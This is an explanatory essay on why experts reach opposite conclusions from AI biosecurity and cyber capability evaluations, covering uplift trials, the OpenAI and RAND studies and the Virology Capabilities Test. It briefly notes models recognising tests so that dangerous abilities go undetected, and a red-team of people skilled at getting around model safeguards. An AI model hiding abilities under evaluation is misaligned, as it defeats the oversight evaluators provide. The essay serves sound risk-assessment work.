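# How experts draw opposite conclusions from the same AI capability results

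## From a test result to a judgement of risk

A capability finding is a published result about what an AI model, or a person using one, managed to do in a test. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofit evaluators publish such findings about frontier models, the most capable models at the time. The findings cover subjects ranging from virology and computer hacking to ordinary software work and AI research.

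*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that twelve developers had published frontier safety policies by April 2026. Nearly all of these policies set capability levels for weapons and hacking at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to write out how each serious risk could come about and then test for it, according to CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

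Specialists often draw opposite conclusions from the same finding. Some see a warning, some see reassurance, and some think the test measured the wrong thing. They disagree partly because a test score is not a measure of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes safety thresholds on the same grounds, because developers define them by what a model can do, which is only where the risk starts.

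### The kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or short tasks that researchers give a model and mark automatically. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as reading the biology literature and manipulating DNA sequences. Researchers can run the same benchmark on every new model and compare the scores, at least until the best models get nearly everything right and their scores are too close to distinguish them. But benchmarks don't involve a human user, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, regard them as poor predictors of what happens when people use a model for real work. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways that people can misread a benchmark score and draw unsupported conclusions from it.

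The number of tries a model gets at a task can greatly change its test result. Zhang asks whether testers should allow five or a hundred. If a model solves a task on 3% of its tries, it has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and about a 95% chance in a hundred. Which figure better describes the danger depends on how many failures an attacker could tolerate and whether they could recognise a success.

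In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from a model. A biologist might test whether it can plan a new experiment or tell a promising idea from a poor one. Red-teamers can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But they usually have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the model added to what they could have done without it. The result also depends heavily on who the experts were and what resources they had.

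For a simulated attack, researchers build a practice target, such as a small computer network with planted weaknesses, and watch how far a model gets into it. In simple versions, called "capture the flag" exercises, the attacker must find a hidden piece of text. The recurring doubt is whether the practice targets resemble the real world closely enough, which a researcher working on a hacking study described to Paskov and colleagues as one big challenge. For instance, a practice network may have nobody watching for intruders.

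Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A randomised trial measures it by assigning people or tasks by chance to AI access or no AI access, which lets researchers credit the difference in performance to the model. The performance of the people without the model is the baseline. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Six of the studies were about biology. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons.

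Trials can also mislead when people in the control group use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now contain AI features and that participants who are supposed to work without AI may use a commercial chatbot after hours. Either one narrows the gap between the groups and makes uplift look smaller than it is.

Small samples also make it easy to read too much into a null result. If 4 of 20 people with the model finish a laboratory task, against 1 of 20 without it, the difference is fourfold, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. One reader will report "no significant uplift" and another "four times as many successes", and both will be describing the numbers correctly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore recommends that researchers state what their sample was too small to show.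 *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further. After a trial of its protocol on volunteers, it abandons formal significance testing for such studies and recommends describing in detail how the AI changes the way people work. This gives a fuller account but no single number on which readers might agree.

The newest kind of evidence comes from outside evaluators who study a company's internal data, tools and staff. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it shows the material to experts who hold no equity in the company. According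 to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, internal tools and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

Evaluators with this access see far more than any benchmark could reveal, but their readers may see very little of it. A separate report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Anthropic co-founder conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, rather than just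 read a score.

### From score to harm

Whether this evidence is alarming depends on the threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and which step stops them now. Help that greatly improves a beginner's chances of success may be worthless to a state laboratory.

Developers are often vague about the attacker they have in mind. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the twelve safety policies. The most specific, from the developer Magic, is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others use phrases like "well-resourced" without defining them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker for either weapons or hacking. Two experts can therefore read the same threshold with different attackers in mind.

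Once the attacker is specified, six things must hold before a high score turns into damage.

1. The score is valid: the model really has the ability that the test is supposed to measure. It might have seen the answers in training, which would inflate the score. The error can also run the other way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that a dangerous ability could go undetected.
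2. The ability carries over to real work. Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is one thing and performing it is another, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.
3. The help relieves the step that currently stops the attacker.
4. Someone tries.
5. Defences fail, whether those are the developer's own safeguards, a company's security staff or a public health system.
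6. Serious harm follows.

Murray and colleagues turn such a chain into a calculation. Risk is the frequency with which people start an attack, multiplied by the probability that every step succeeds, multiplied by the harm if it does. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a model's effect on risk depends heavily on which step it helps with. In an invented attack with four steps, three succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 1% of the time, so the whole attack works about 0.7% of the time. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises that to 0.8%. A model that lifts the hard step from 1% to 10% raises it to 7.3%, ten times the original figure. A score on a benchmark of the easy step could therefore be more impressive than a score on the hard step and still have almost no bearing on the risk.

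The frequency term is easy to overlook because tests of skill don't measure it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the same six-step method to hacking, distinguishes three ways AI can help an attacker: by improving the odds of success, by allowing more attacks, and by making it possible to go after larger and better-defended victims. A model that taught hackers nothing new could still raise the total damage by letting each of them attack more often.

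Most tests provide evidence on whether the score is valid and sometimes on whether the ability carries over outside the test. A good trial with realistic tasks may also provide evidence on the step that stops attackers. For the remaining links between score and risk, analysts rely on historical rates and expert opinion. Murray and colleagues ask specialists to assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest a model can solve, and then to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step. The specialists make their estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them.

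This makes the guesses explicit, but there is little evidence that they are good. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real harm from AI to validate such models against.

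### How much a result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and Murray and colleagues describe Bayesian methods as a standard tool of risk analysis. It needs two inputs. The prior is how likely someone thought a claim was before seeing the new result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

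new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model gets an alarming score on a test, and such a score is four times as likely if the model would substantially help novices cause mass harm as it is if the model would not. A sceptic who put the probability of that help at 1% before seeing the score had odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 99, so the sceptic's new probability is 4/103, a little under 4%. The table compares this sceptic with two readers who both began at 50%, one of whom thinks the test has no bearing on the hazard.

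| Reader | Before | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | New odds | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |
| Undecided | 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Doubts the test | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The sceptic and the undecided reader agree about the strength of the evidence. Both multiplied their odds by four, but the gap between their estimates grew from 49 percentage points to 76. This is the simplest way for reasonable people to end up further apart than they began. The sceptic would also change their mind with more evidence. Three independent results of the same strength would bring the sceptic to 39%, and a fourth to 72%. Running similar questions past the same model four times would not produce four independent results.

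Other readers doubt the test itself. If a harmless model is just as likely to score high as a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a high score should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. These readers might think that every recent model does well on the questions, and that what holds novices back is the laboratory work. More results from the same test won't change their estimate, but results from a different test might.

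Evaluation reports give a score but not the likelihood ratio. Readers estimate the ratio themselves, usually without writing it down, based on how they judge the links between the score and harm.

Two tests can also have the same ratio for an alarming result but differ in how reassuring a clean result is. If one test gives an alarming result for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and another does so for 40% and 10%, the ratio for an alarming result is 4 on both. A clean result on the first test has a ratio of 20 to 80, or one quarter, which would take the undecided reader from 50% down to 20%. A clean result on the second has a ratio of 60 to 90, or two thirds, which would take that reader only to 40%.

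David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, seems to have had tests like the latter in mind when he told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but, in words that Zhang quotes, "cannot show that it is safe." As a matter of probability, this is slightly too strong. If a positive result would have been evidence of danger, a negative result must be some evidence of safety, though it may be very weak evidence, especially if the testers did not try hard or the model recognised the test.

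### Three separate disputes

Experts who disagree over a finding may be disagreeing about what the researchers measured. Paskov and colleagues sort these measurement problems using standard social science terms. Construct validity is how well a study represents what it is meant to represent. A trial loses some of it if the company updates the model halfway through. Internal validity is whether the study identifies cause and effect. Secret access to a chatbot in the control group weakens it. Better data or a better design can often settle these disputes.

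Experts may also accept the measurement and disagree about what it implies. They may disagree about external validity (whether a result holds for other people and settings), the choice of threat model, anything in the chain after the test ends, or how the result would change over time. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that readers conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would do it after a few more years of practice with the same model. A trial of beginners addresses the first question, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs an answer to the second, particularly if anybody can download the model and nobody can recall it.

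Even if experts agreed on all of that, they would still have to decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Two people could both put the probability of such help at 4% and still disagree about whether the companies were right to do so, because they differ over who should bear the burden of proof.

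## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats

The first clear case is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024. It tested GPT-4, which newer models superseded long ago, so the result tells us little about the risk from AI today. But the study is small enough to check by hand, and some readers used its few numbers to argue that GPT-4 was close to harmless, while others used the same numbers to argue that it was alarming.

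OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn if a model gave malicious actors meaningfully more access to dangerous information than the internet already does. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, on five written research tasks, one for each stage from planning a biological threat to releasing it. They did no laboratory work. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4, graded the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps) and completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry them out).

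OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and gave the students the ordinary version with its safeguards.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | No refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| 50 students | Standard | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. OpenAI found no clear effect on how innovative the answers were, how long they took or how hard people found the tasks. None of the gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

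Some coverage was more reassuring than that. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article in an AI newsletter, described the additional risk as negligible. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, looked at the same charts and thought they should leave people "more worried than comforted."

### The correction for multiple comparisons

Marcus mainly objects to how OpenAI decided which results were significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Anyone who runs many tests will get a few low p-values by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the term, gives the example of a study with five comparisons, which would use a cut-off of 0.01 for each.

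OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five metrics for each of five tasks in two groups, a total of 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, each needed a p-value of 0.001 or lower to be significant. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvement. With 25 people per arm, a difference had to be about 0.92 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within an arm) to be significant with the correction, and about 0.47 without it. So if GPT-4 really raised scores by half a standard deviation, an uncorrected test would detect it about 54% of the time and a corrected one about 8% of the time.

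Marcus argues that the correction is for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever looks interesting. This study had an obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test could answer it. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the study had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction.

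I think the correction was defensible for the 50 separate comparisons. At a cut-off of 0.05, two or three of them would come out significant on average even if GPT-4 had no effect, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unadjusted comparisons among the threats to a trial's conclusions. But the correction was a poor way to answer the overall question, for which the usual approach is to choose the main test before collecting data. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* (2025), a guide for medical researchers, recommends that a trial's protocol name one primary outcome and specify any correction. OpenAI listed five outcome metrics and did not designate one as primary. If it had named total accuracy in advance, Marcus would be right. Total accuracy is a natural choice, but its defenders chose it after seeing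 the data, so its p-value needs some adjustment, though far less than a fiftyfold one.

The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, and these overlapped a lot because the same people did all five tasks and each answer received both an accuracy and a completeness score.

That overlap supports Marcus's point about the correction but weakens two of his other arguments, which treat the comparisons as independent. He quotes a colleague's observation that nine of the ten accuracy comparisons (five tasks in each of two groups) favoured GPT-4. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, the probability of at least nine of the ten going the same way, in either direction, would be 22/1024, or about 0.02. Marcus makes a similar argument about the experts alone, whom GPT-4 helped on all five tasks. The probability of five independent coin flips all favouring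 GPT-4 is 1/32.

But the five results are not independent, as coin flips are. If the 25 experts with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better at research than the 25 without it, they would tend to score higher on every task. If the results on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, luck alone would favour GPT-4 on all five tasks one time in six. The consistent direction is still some evidence of a real gain, but weaker than it would be if the results were independent.

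### Four successes against one

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, a rough threshold for concern. On one task, 1 of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 4 of the 25 with it. Marcus points out that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed, and finds it shocking that OpenAI and the media passed over this.

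Five successes can establish little about the difference between the arms, as Fisher's exact test shows. The test calculates how often chance would divide five successes at least this unevenly between two equal arms. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose which five of the 50 people succeed, and in 738,760 of them, one arm has at least four of the five. Dividing the second number by the first gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.35. OpenAI used a related test, Barnard's, and also found no significant difference. With one success in the control arm, the GPT-4 arm would have needed seven for the Fisher p-value to drop below 0.05. To have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 16%, a study would need roughly 100 people per arm.

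"Not significant" and "four times as many" are both accurate descriptions of the result, but neither is a good summary. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to about 31 points in favour of GPT-4. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and also with an effect that would worry nearly everyone.

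This is the distinction between absence of evidence and evidence of absence. An ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it (Halsey 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need a different procedure, such as the one described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens 2017). They first state the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out effects that large. OpenAI could not have done this convincingly because, as it said itself, nobody knew how large a gain in information would be dangerous.

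This makes "at most" the weakest part of OpenAI's wording, because it suggests a ceiling. The 0.88 points is the study's central estimate for experts, and the true gain could be larger. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. For the same reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting raw and corrected p-values side by side and making no claim of safety without an equivalence test. Much of Marcus's critique is therefore about the headline, since he and OpenAI agreed on most of the statistical limitations.

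### RAND's red-team study

In the same month, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published a study that seemed to confirm the reassuring reading. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Specialists scored each plan's biology and operations from 1 to 9, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a viability score.

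Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points with a p-value of 0.64. The specialists judged none of the plans satisfactory, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help plan a biological attack.

Twelve teams is a very small sample, though. RAND's published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. As a share of the scale, the upper end is about as large as the gain OpenAI measured among its experts. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but the two studies do not contradict each other.

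Results from three extra teams suggest that RAND's scores were so noisy because who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Two of the teams had little experience with biology or language models, and they came last and third from last even though they had a model. The third consisted of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and it got the highest score of all 15 teams, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature. The specialists also scored this team's plan without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

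The models in RAND's study may also have done badly because they refused to help. One refused to answer so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. OpenAI suggested that its use of a version of GPT-4 without refusals might help explain why it saw gains where RAND did not. However, only the experts in OpenAI's study used that version, and the students had to spend time working around safeguards. Marcus concluded from the scores that non-experts were less of a concern, but the study can't show whether novices gain less from models in general or only gained less from the version they used.

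Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Replication of null results* that two non-significant studies should not be treated as support for each other, because studies with small enough samples will nearly always "agree" in this way, whatever the truth is. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) nevertheless relied partly on the RAND and OpenAI results when they wrote in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that current language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They noted the small samples, and they also argued, without relying on p-values, that information is only one part of an attack.

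Developers have continued to use trials of this kind in release decisions. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six-hour exercises in which pairs of people planned attacks with or without the model. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk of release to be low. Because Meta had calculated beforehand how many participants it needed, its null result is more informative than one from a study that could detect only huge effects. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers compare their model with a rival, Kimi K3, in a small trial. The difference was not significant, but they still interpreted it as a "slight observed relative safety advantage". Marcus also drew a conclusion from the direction of a non-significant difference, but his was alarming.

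### What a mild gain would mean for harm

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the conclusions of both reports may overstate their results. RAND tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI tested whether they could find information, but neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. Walsh also objected that OpenAI's scoring gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

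Suppose, however, that the fourfold difference was real, and that a model raises the chance of getting the information right from 4% to 16%. If the rest of the attack succeeds once in 10,000 tries (an invented figure), the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 4 in a million to 16 in a million. Peppin and colleagues would point out that both numbers are tiny, and Marcus that one success could be as deadly as Covid-19. If a successful attack killed a million people, the expected deaths per attempt would rise from 4 to 16. The two sides can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether the change is "mild".

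The fourfold figure probably wouldn't carry over to a real attack, because OpenAI's participants spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each task, while an attacker has months. If a determined expert would find the same information in a week of searching, the model saves a week and barely changes the chance of success. OpenAI's observations support this view. Its staff were surprised by how much dangerous material they could find with a quick search, and suspected that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was what held attackers back. The historical record is also consistent with this view, since Mouton and colleagues cite a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

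Marcus uses the time limit to argue the opposite. A group with months to work, and a model to consult after each failure, might gain much more than one person in an afternoon. The OpenAI study provides no evidence on this, because its participants had no failed experiments to ask about. Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey, later argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on a lack of tacit knowledge to stop attackers. Later tests of newer models on laboratory troubleshooting, and a large trial with novices in a laboratory, bear more directly on how much models help with laboratory work.

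In 2024 there was also no agreed size of effect that would count as dangerous. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, try to set such a standard in advance. They specify who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack a plan must cover and what comparison will establish uplift, and they require the uplift to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. When they applied this framework to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, plans that people wrote with a model sometimes contained expert-quality instructions, but only the radiological scenarios showed confirmed uplift. Readers could still draw opposite conclusions from that result, depending on whether they worry about the quality of the instructions or the difference from the baseline.

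## The Virology Capabilities Test and reasoning models

OpenAI's staff suspected in 2024 that attackers lacked laboratory access and expertise more than information. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, measures one part of that expertise, the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, built it with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The OpenAI and RAND studies compared people with and without a model, but the VCT compares models working alone with human experts, so it doesn't measure uplift. Some readers have treated it as if it did.

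The best model in April 2025 scored about twice as high as the experts. Few people dispute the scores, but people disagree about whether good written advice on failed experiments brings an untrained person much closer to making a weapon.

### How the test works

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each virologist had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Each question describes an experiment with a puzzling or disappointing result, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

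Other virologists then reviewed and edited the questions anonymously, without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio also dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio omitted general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. Laboratories use the remaining methods every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio points out that the test does not measure hazard as such.

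The published scores come from a multiple-response format, in which the test-taker must select all the correct answers. This is much harder than picking one answer from a list. Suppose a question has five statements and the test-taker must judge all of them correctly. Someone who is right about 74% of individual statements would get only 22% of the questions right, and someone who is right about 85% would get 44%. The experts scored roughly 22%, and the best model in April 2025 scored roughly 44%. I chose five statements for illustration, and real statements within a question aren't independent, but a twofold gap in scores can come from a much smaller gap in accuracy on individual statements. Strict scoring is still defensible, since one wrong detail can ruin an experiment.

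For the human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to answer only questions in areas they had named as their specialties, so a specialist in one technique lost no points for knowing little about another. The virologists could use the internet. SecureBio then compared each expert's score with the model's score on the same questions.

### What the scores were

OpenAI's o3 had the top score in April 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering. The table shows its result alongside some earlier and later ones.

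| Test-taker | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in their own specialties | 22.1% (average) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026, before release) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | about 54% | 100% |

The 94% is the share of experts o3 outscored, but o3 failed more than half of the questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the number of experts as three dozen, and the first three shares in the table all fit a panel of 36. On that count, o3 beat 34 experts, and each expert accounts for nearly three percentage points. If the 36 were a random sample of similar specialists, the result would be compatible with o3 beating about 81% to 99% of such specialists. SecureBio recruited partly at a conference and partly by email, so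 the sample was not random.

The 94% also doesn't mean that o3 is a better virologist than 94% of virologists, since the test involved no laboratory work. Nor does it mean that a beginner with o3 would outperform the experts by the same margin. In a study by the AI company Scale AI, published in February 2026 and reported by Hindustan Times, biology novices who took the test with help from language models scored 28%, a little above the experts' average. The latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The newspaper describes this as on a par with teams of top virologists, a level that forecasters had earlier tied to estimates of pandemic risk. Those model scores are higher than SecureBio's own results from the same period, so the study probably used a different part of the test or different settings.

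SecureBio was surprised by how badly individual experts did. Its explanation is that each answer key represents what several virologists agreed on, and that models are good at finding this consensus because their training text contains so much of it. The test therefore compares one virologist's experience with the pooled experience of a field. Whether that comparison is fair depends on the attacker. A model that replaces expert colleagues could matter a great deal to a lone amateur, who has none to ask, but less to a state laboratory that already has them.

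Expert scores also vary a lot from test to test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), in which OpenAI describes two models that anyone can download, uses a different set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. All the models beat the average human score on that set, which was 40%, nearly double the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model from February 2024, already outscored the median expert, and reasoning models widened the gap. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that the top score on the test rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, which implies that the top score in November 2022 was about 11% or lower.

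### Why the test's makers were worried

Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the test, told Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the results made him a "little nervous". He argued that many past attempts to make biological weapons had failed because the people involved could not get the right expertise, and that nearly anyone could now consult a patient, non-judgmental AI virology expert. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that earlier models had a lot of theoretical knowledge but little of the practical kind, and that this had changed. He thought it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Both supported continued access for legitimate scientists.

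AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) takes the argument further and claims that language models raise the risk of biological attack by orders of magnitude. It compares a few hundred virologists from top programmes, nearly all of whom have no wish to start a pandemic, with the hundreds of millions of people who can use a language model. It argues that the more people are able to cause a pandemic, the more likely it is that one of them wants to.

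The size of the increase depends on how many of those users could finish the laboratory work with a model's help, and on how many people could do it already. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose that 300 million people use language models and that one in 100,000 of them becomes newly capable, which is 3,000 people. Adding them would make a pool of 300 eleven times as large, but a pool of 30,000 only 10% larger. I made up the one-in-100,000 rate, and the VCT provides no evidence for it or any other rate.

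AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument when it criticises companies' thresholds for concern. It says some are now so high that a real virologist would fall below them, despite having enough skill to cause serious harm.

### Two critiques of the evidence

Peppin and colleagues finished their review in December 2024, four months before the VCT came out. They argued that anyone claiming AI increases biological risk needs a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and found existing studies speculative or immature in their methods. They knew of no empirical study of the connection between getting information from a language model and completing the later steps of an attack. They recommended analysing the whole chain, including materials, specialist skills and laboratories, instead of focusing on models' biological knowledge.

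By these standards, the VCT is better than much of what came before. The earliest study that Peppin and colleagues reviewed had students use language models to plan an attack, with no comparison group. The VCT has an expert baseline, and an attempt to answer its questions with a search engine failed. But it still tests only what models know, so it adds nothing to what Peppin and colleagues found about how that knowledge connects to the later steps.

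In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than the other common benchmarks. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, tests whether models can find errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

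They nevertheless doubt that a high VCT score is much evidence of weapons risk. They argue that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but that the risk from a model that does well is uncertain. Overall, they concluded that the companies' evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought the danger was plausible and that the evaluations couldn't rule it out.

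Other scientists have continued this criticism. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes his review of the field, written at the University of Virginia, which mostly covers how far the measurements fall short of estimating real-world risk.

### When a benchmark runs out

Ho and Berg found that by mid-2025 most public multiple-choice tests in biology, though not the VCT, were saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the tests to distinguish them. On a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. RAND has also reported that public biology benchmarks are saturated, and in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* a SecureBio researcher said the same of many of the tests SecureBio tracks.

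The VCT is now partly saturated. The share of experts that a model outscores is no longer a useful measure, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the panel. Scores on the test can still rise. SecureBio recorded 52.0% for GPT-5.5, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the newer model. It is unclear how much further scores can rise, because SecureBio noticed a few consistent cases in which models disagreed with the experts' answer keys. If some of the keys are wrong, a perfect model would score below 100%.

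SecureBio wrote a harder test, World Class Biology, on rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Experts score under 15% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. A second version of the VCT is on the way. But in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post from July 2026, Donoughe expects any test that relies on experts to write the answers to stop being useful once models surpass the experts. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments and checking their predictions against what happens. That would measure scientific ability well beyond the experts' own, but it wouldn't address Ho and Berg's doubt, because predicting an experiment's result is different from doing the experiment.

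Saturation also changes which comparison people find natural. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model that its developers tested on the 101 text-only VCT questions. The model did no better than other open models, but about as well as the human experts. Readers who compare it with other models can reasonably conclude that its release adds nothing to what people can already download, while those who compare it with the experts can reasonably conclude that free software now commonly offers expert-level troubleshooting advice.

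### Acting without proof

The team that created the test sent its results to the major AI companies months before publication. Chow reports that xAI then published a risk framework in which it acknowledged the paper and listed safeguards it might use for virology questions. OpenAI said it had added new protections to o3 and o4-mini, and that these had flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand hours of red-teaming. Anthropic had reported its models' VCT scores but had proposed no specific measures in response.

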